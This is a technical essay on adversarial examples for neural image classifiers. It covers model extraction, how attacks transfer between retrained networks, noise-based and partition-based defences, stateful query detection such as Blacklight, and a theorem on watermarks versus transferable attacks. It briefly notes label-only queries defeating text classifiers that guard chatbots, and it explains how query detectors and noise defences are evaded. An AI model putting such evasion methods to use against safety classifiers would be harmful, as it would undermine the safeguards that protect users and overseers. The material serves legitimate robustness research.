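However, Carlini and colleagues make the demanding assumptions that the attacker knows the network's design, can send any input and receives the output with full 64-bit precision. The label-only attack also quickly becomes impractical, because its computing time grows roughly as n·2^(n²+n+k) for n hidden units in k layers. This is about 8 million steps for four units in one layer and more than 10³⁴ for ten. The label-only figures in the table come from an untrained network.

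Larger networks are within reach when the attacker sees exact outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the number of units, and applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) objects that earlier researchers had recovered only some of the parameters, or had recovered them all only from models trained on random data. (Carlini and colleagues, though, describe their largest network as trained on MNIST.)

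Learning a complete boundary by extraction takes many queries. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter on their largest network. At that rate, ResNet-50 would take about 750 million queries, even if the method worked on a network of that size. Attackers who only want adversarial images need a tiny fraction of that, so they must be succeeding with knowledge of only a small part of the boundary. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that label-only queries had also defeated text classifiers guarding deployed chatbots.

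### Where retrained networks differ

Some evidence suggests high entropy. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that training the same design on the same data can reach vastly different solutions in each run. The predicted labels change on some inputs, and the scores can vary considerably even where every run gets the label right.

Networks can also differ in how they misclassify adversarial inputs. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) compared the wrong labels that two networks give when an attack transfers. The second network usually made the same mistake as the first. But it gave a substantial minority of inputs a different wrong label, even when the two networks had the same design and starting weights and differed only in random details such as the order of the training images. For one-step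 targeted attacks on such pairs, the share was about 20% on STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. Larger perturbations produced more matching mistakes but did not reduce the share of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues also designed single perturbations to push two networks towards different labels. This worked more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. To find out what the perturbations contained, they attacked two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, then trained new networks on the altered images. A new ResNet-18 scored 50.1% on real images when trained with the labels chosen for the first network, and 59.2% with those chosen for the second. Guessing would give 10%. The altered images therefore contained useful patterns for both labels, and the two original networks evidently weighted these patterns differently.

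These results show that retrained networks differ in ways that affect how well an attacker can predict a particular wrong label. An untargeted attacker doesn't need to predict it. If one network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog and another classifies it as a frog, the attack has succeeded on both. Uncertainty about the boundary between "dog" and "frog" adds to the entropy of the whole decision boundary but doesn't make this attack harder.

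Even the boundary around the correct class may vary in many details from one training run to another, but an attacker can ignore those details by aiming at weaknesses that most runs share. Tramèr and colleagues' fully connected MNIST networks shared more than half of the adversarial directions found on one of them, which suggests that networks can have a large part of their weaknesses in common, at least when they are simple.

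An attacker can look for the shared part with an ensemble attack, which Waseda and colleagues tested. They made 5,000 targeted adversarial images for a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16, then repeated the test with a DenseNet-121 added as a second surrogate.

| Result | ResNet-18 as surrogate | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
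| Both fooled, different labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same label | 426 | 842 |

With two surrogates, the attack failed much more often on ResNet-18, but the number of images that fooled both ResNet-18 and VGG-16 rose from 676 to 1,058. That tradeoff is good for an attacker who doesn't know which network they face. The whole increase came from images that both networks gave the same wrong label, while the number given different wrong labels fell slightly. Waseda and colleagues explain that the ensemble attack drops patterns that only one network uses and keeps those that several use.

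### The missing measurement

A direct test would apply one fixed perturbation map to many networks trained by the same learning algorithm, each with a new seed and a new training sample. For each network, researchers would estimate the best white-box success rate within a given perturbation limit and check whether the map achieves at least half that rate. The share of networks on which it does is a lower estimate of P, the quantity in Głuch and Urbanke's theorem.

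Ordinary transfer tests come close to this, because an attack on a fixed surrogate assigns an altered version to every image and so is already a perturbation map. But researchers usually report the average success rate over images, often for only one target of each design, and that average doesn't determine P. Suppose a white-box attacker can fool every network on every image, and the map's average success rate over many retrained networks is 40%. If the map fools each network on 40% of images, it never reaches the required half, and the estimate of P is 0. If it instead fools 40% of the networks on every image and the rest on none, the estimate is 0.4.

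Katzir and Elovici's test on 100 retrained networks is closer to what is needed. But their images lay right at the surrogate's boundary, so the results don't show how well a map could work with larger perturbations.

A good candidate for the fixed map would be an attack on the average loss of many networks trained by the same algorithm. It would be tested on networks that weren't used to make it. Giving each network its own training sample would be harder, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and the samples would have to be small or overlap.

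The result could show low entropy more easily than high entropy. If the map worked on 300 of 1,000 new networks, P would be about 0.3 or more, and the theorem could guarantee that an attack needs at most about two queries' worth of information (log₂(0.99/0.3) ≈ 1.7). If it worked on none, that map would probably succeed on fewer than 0.3% of training runs, but a different map might still succeed on most of them.

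## Defences that add randomness, watch queries or make models differ

If attackers need few queries because they can predict much of the decision boundary, making the boundary less predictable should force them to use more. If attacks transfer because models share weaknesses, training models to have different weaknesses should reduce transfer. Researchers have tried both approaches, and have also tried to detect attackers by looking for suspicious queries, which leaves the boundary unchanged.

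### A secret partition

Głuch and Urbanke describe a "universal defence" that works on top of any classifier, using a method from *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. The defender randomly divides the input space into small cells and keeps the division secret. The original classifier labels a sample of normal inputs from each cell, and the majority label becomes the answer for every input in that cell. Taking the majority label corrects isolated mistakes, and the new decision boundary runs only along cell walls, whose positions the attacker doesn't know.

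No cell may be wider than the separation s, the smallest distance between two normal inputs with different correct labels. All normal inputs in a cell then have the same correct label, and the defence mislabels the cell only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of them. The defence therefore at most doubles the ordinary error rate.

To turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the attacker has to move the input across a wall. With a suitable random partition in d dimensions, the chance that a wall separates two points a distance ε apart is at most about ε√d/s. Over k queries, the attacker's chance is at most k times as large. The number of queries an attack needs is therefore at least of the order of

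s / (√d · ε)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and perturbations a thousandth of the separation, this gives about 18 queries, multiplied by a constant that the proof does not specify.

This is a weak guarantee for photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so the formula can guarantee at most 1/ε queries, however well separated the classes are. An L2 perturbation of 0.25 fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, and for a perturbation of that size the formula can guarantee at most four queries. The defence can also be slow to run in high dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke treat it as a first example and write that an efficient version guaranteeing a number of queries exponential in d would arguably solve the whole problem.

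The defence shows that adding entropy can force an attacker to send more queries. We can't infer from this whether trained networks lack entropy without it, because the guarantee is the same whether or not the original boundary is predictable.

### Fixed secrets and fresh noise

The defender draws the partition once, so a given input always gets the same label. This secret adds entropy to the boundary, which can also hinder an attacker who sends no queries and relies on transfer. But every trained network already has such a secret in its random seed, and many attacks still transfer between networks trained with different seeds. A fixed secret therefore helps only if it moves the weaknesses an attacker would use.

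Fresh noise on each query reduces the information in each answer. If noise flips a yes-or-no answer a quarter of the time, the answer carries at most 0.19 bits instead of 1, so the attacker needs at least five times as many queries to learn the same amount. The noise doesn't change the network or its weaknesses, and it adds no entropy to the underlying boundary, so an image that transfers with some margin should still work.

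The defender can also combine the two ideas by redrawing the partition after every query. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* shows that the attacker's chance of success on each attempt then stays at or below roughly ε√d/s, however many queries came before, because earlier answers give no information about the new partition. This requires a new classifier for every query. The same image may also get different labels at different times, which is awkward for honest users, but an altered image that worked once may also fail the next time.

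### Noise in inputs, features and scores

A simpler defence adds random noise to every incoming image. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed what this does to an attacker who estimates slopes. The attacker takes a step of size μ in a random direction u and compares the scores before and after, but the defender's noise changes both images:

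[F(x + μu + νv₁) − F(x + νv₂)] / μ

Here v₁ and v₂ are fresh random directions, and ν sets the size of the defender's noise. If F is roughly linear, the error in the measured slope is typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the slope. To estimate the gradient as accurately as without the noise, the attacker then needs 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many random directions, which is three times as many when ν = μ and nine times as many when ν = 2μ. Qin and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't assume linearity, also depends on ν/μ. It gives an upper bound on the attacker's queries, so it suggests how the number of queries varies with ν/μ but can't guarantee that an attack will be slow.

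An attacker can respond with larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that natural evolution strategies almost never failed when μ and ν were both 0.01. But larger steps measure the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased this attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can't raise ν freely either, because noise causes mistakes on ordinary images. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images allows somewhat more noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that noise too weak to stop white-box attacks still hinders query attacks, which have to measure small differences between scores.

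The defender can also add noise to the output of an inner layer, or to the raw scores from which the network computes its confidence scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the raw scores by a new random number m for each query. This raises the ratio between any two labels' confidence scores to the power m, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1.4 when m = 0.5 and 1,024 when m = 10. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same, but the scores vary so much that the attacker can hardly tell whether a change to the image helped.

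The table shows how often Square Attack fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in that paper's tests, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded. The middle columns compare 1,000 search steps that each use one answer with 1,000 steps that each average ten answers. The last column shows results for up to 10,000 queries without averaging, on a different sample of images.

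| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | 1,000 steps, one answer each | 1,000 steps, ten answers each | Up to 10,000 queries, no averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.8 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.4 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Inner-layer noise | 0.6 | 58.9% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| Raw-score noise | 0.4 | 56.5% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

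Averaging repeated queries makes each step more reliable, but an attacker with 10,000 queries did about as well by taking more steps. For gradient estimates, trying new directions is also better for the attacker than repeating queries. Under the linear approximation, repeating every query k times raises the factor on the number of queries needed from 1 + 2(ν/μ)² to k + 2(ν/μ)². The number of queries matters more than averaging, since 10,000 were enough to fool the network on most images under every defence except random scaling.

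Random scaling may be weaker than its row suggests. It multiplies all the raw scores by the same m, so an attacker who sees accurate confidence scores for three labels can cancel it. The difference between the logarithms of two confidence scores is m times the difference between the raw scores, so dividing one such difference by another removes m. The resulting ratio isn't random and can still reach zero at the boundary. The paper's adaptive tests of random scaling use averaging, which is much less direct. When m is so large that the scores round to 1 and 0, the division fails, but the attacker still sees the label. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that the defence does little against label-only attacks, and near the boundary labels are almost as informative as scores.

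The same paper shows that an attacker can weaken a defence that distorts scores without randomness. An earlier defence, AAA, reshapes the scores so that following them leads the attacker the wrong way. It cut Square Attack's success rate to 45.8%, but an attacker who reversed direction after every ten failed steps raised it to 81.4%.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, and stateful detection keeps a record of past queries to detect this pattern. Blacklight, a well-known system, cuts each image into small windows and turns each window into a short code, or hash. It stores these hashes and flags a new image if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier one. Because Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, spreading them over several accounts doesn't help an attacker.

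Honest users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. The system first groups similar queries, using hashes that depend on a secret random value, then examines how the confidence scores change over time within each group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack should be correlated from one query to the next. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of innocent frames to be independent, but this is doubtful for real video, where neighbouring frames often show the same scene under the same light.

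In their tests, the system detected up to 100% of attack sequences from the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack. It raised false alarms on at most 6% of innocent sequences, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier systems. That is a large reduction, but 6% could still be too many for a busy service. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, a 6% false-alarm rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every attack. Adaptive attackers have also beaten earlier versions of stateful detection.

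Query detection protects a model only to the extent that the attacker has to query it. A transfer attacker may send a single image, so the detector has nothing to compare it with. Square Attack's initial stripes were enough to fool one ImageNet network on at least half of the images, so the detector would often see only one query there too. A low-entropy boundary can therefore weaken this defence indirectly, because attackers can succeed before they have sent enough similar images to be detected.

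### Training models to differ

To reduce transfer, a defender can train two networks together and penalise them for having similar loss gradients g₁ and g₂ at the same image. In its simplest form, the training minimises

L₁ + L₂ + λ · cos²(g₁, g₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the networks' ordinary losses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As the transfer tests in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* showed, training for less similar gradients can work.

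Under the first-order condition for transfer, an attack needs a gradient alignment of at least m/ε, where m is now the distance to the target's boundary. For an ordinary ResNet-50, m is at most about 0.2. An L-infinity perturbation of 16/255 can have an L2 length ε of 24, so an alignment of 0.008 could be enough, which is about three times the alignment expected by chance. To stop such an attack, the penalty would have to make the gradients almost exactly perpendicular. At 4/255, the length is 6 and the required alignment is about 0.03, near the top of the range that Liu, Chen and colleagues measured between ordinary ImageNet networks. Less similar gradients should therefore help most against small perturbations.

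Measured transfer also depends heavily on this limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) reports results for the transfer attack OPS, built on an ordinary ResNet-50, against three other ordinary networks. The attack fooled them 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

Adversarial training instead moves the boundary further away, so an attack needs better-aligned gradients to transfer. But it also makes the networks' remaining weaknesses more alike. At 4/255, a plain iterated attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time and the other three only 2.8% of the time. Among four adversarially trained networks of the same designs, white-box attacks succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, and transfer averaged 5.8%. Each pair's transfer rate was on average about 18% of the target's white-box rate, a larger share than among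 the ordinary networks.

Attacks rarely transferred between two models that shared an architecture but were trained differently. Attacks crafted on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time.

The closest match was between two image encoders, the parts of vision-language models that process pictures. Attacks on FARE, an adversarially trained encoder, fooled a system using another one, SimCLIP, on 11.6% of inputs, while a white-box attack on the SimCLIP system succeeded on 12.8%. The transferred attacks succeeded about nine-tenths as often as the white-box attack, well above the half that Głuch and Urbanke's definition of success requires. Both encoders started from the pretrained network CLIP, which probably helped the attacks transfer. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks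 on CLIP itself almost never fooled the systems with robust encoders.

The highest rates came from purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, by blurring it, compressing it or running it through a diffusion model. Attacks built through one diffusion purifier, again at 4/255, got past eight others between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. But every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The paper points out that access to the shared classifier wasn't enough by itself, since attacks built through a simple blur got past the diffusion purifier DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how well an attacker without the classifier would do.

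A provider who secretly switches among eight models at random adds at most three bits of entropy. If one perturbation map works on all eight, those bits don't make the attack any harder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore recommends that defenders try to give their models different weaknesses, as well as making each one robust.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

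For some tasks, a good defence may not exist at all. By the theorem of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a learnable task that has no defence must have a watermark or a transferable attack. If e is the error rate that ordinary learning achieves, the three terms mean roughly the following:

- A watermark lets an owner show that someone is using a copy of their model. The owner trains an accurate classifier and prepares test inputs that look normal. Someone who trains their own model can answer them with an error rate of at most 2e, but someone who has the owner's model and too little computing power to replace it can't.
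- An adversarial defence is an accurate classifier with an alarm. The alarm must stay silent on normal inputs. Whatever a computationally limited attacker sends, either the classifier gets at most 7e of it wrong or the alarm goes off.
- A transferable attack produces normal-looking inputs on which every computationally limited opponent has an error rate above 2e.

The proof sets up a game between someone who plants a watermark and a remover who tries to defeat it. Each player chooses from all programs up to a certain size, so the game is finite and has an equilibrium, a pair of (possibly randomised) strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the remover does well at equilibrium, a defender can reuse the remover's strategy. The defender trains a classifier, runs the strategy on incoming inputs, and raises the alarm if the strategy detects a test or its answers often differ from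 the classifier's. If the remover does badly, the test inputs are a watermark if people who train their own models can still answer them, and a transferable attack if they can't.

One transferable attack uses encryption. The inputs are points on a circle, each labelled by which side of a hidden line it lies on. Half of the points arrive encrypted in a form that still allows computation on them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and encrypts that point. Opponents can't tell that this point is unusual, and they haven't located the line precisely enough to label it reliably. The attack works even against opponents with considerably more computing power than the attacker. This example falls slightly outside the main theorem because an encrypted input can have many valid answers. The paper also proves that any task with a transferable attack has some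 of the computational hardness on which cryptography relies.

In contrast, tasks whose correct labelling comes from a family with bounded VC dimension have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark, so the three options aren't mutually exclusive.

The theorem leaves open which of the three a real task has, and it guarantees little in practice. The proof shows that a suitable program exists but gives no practical way to find it, and strictly it covers only some input sizes. The defence may also be very weak. If learning the task takes S operations, the defence is guaranteed to withstand only attackers that use fewer than about √S operations. For S = 10¹⁸, that is a billion operations, fewer than ResNet-50 needs to classify one image.

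The transfer rates measured on ImageNet don't show that photographs belong to the third case. The theorem's attacker has no perturbation limit, but must produce inputs that opponents can't distinguish from normal ones. Transfer-attack benchmarks limit the perturbation and don't test whether a detector could recognise the altered images, so a defence that is allowed to raise an alarm might detect them.
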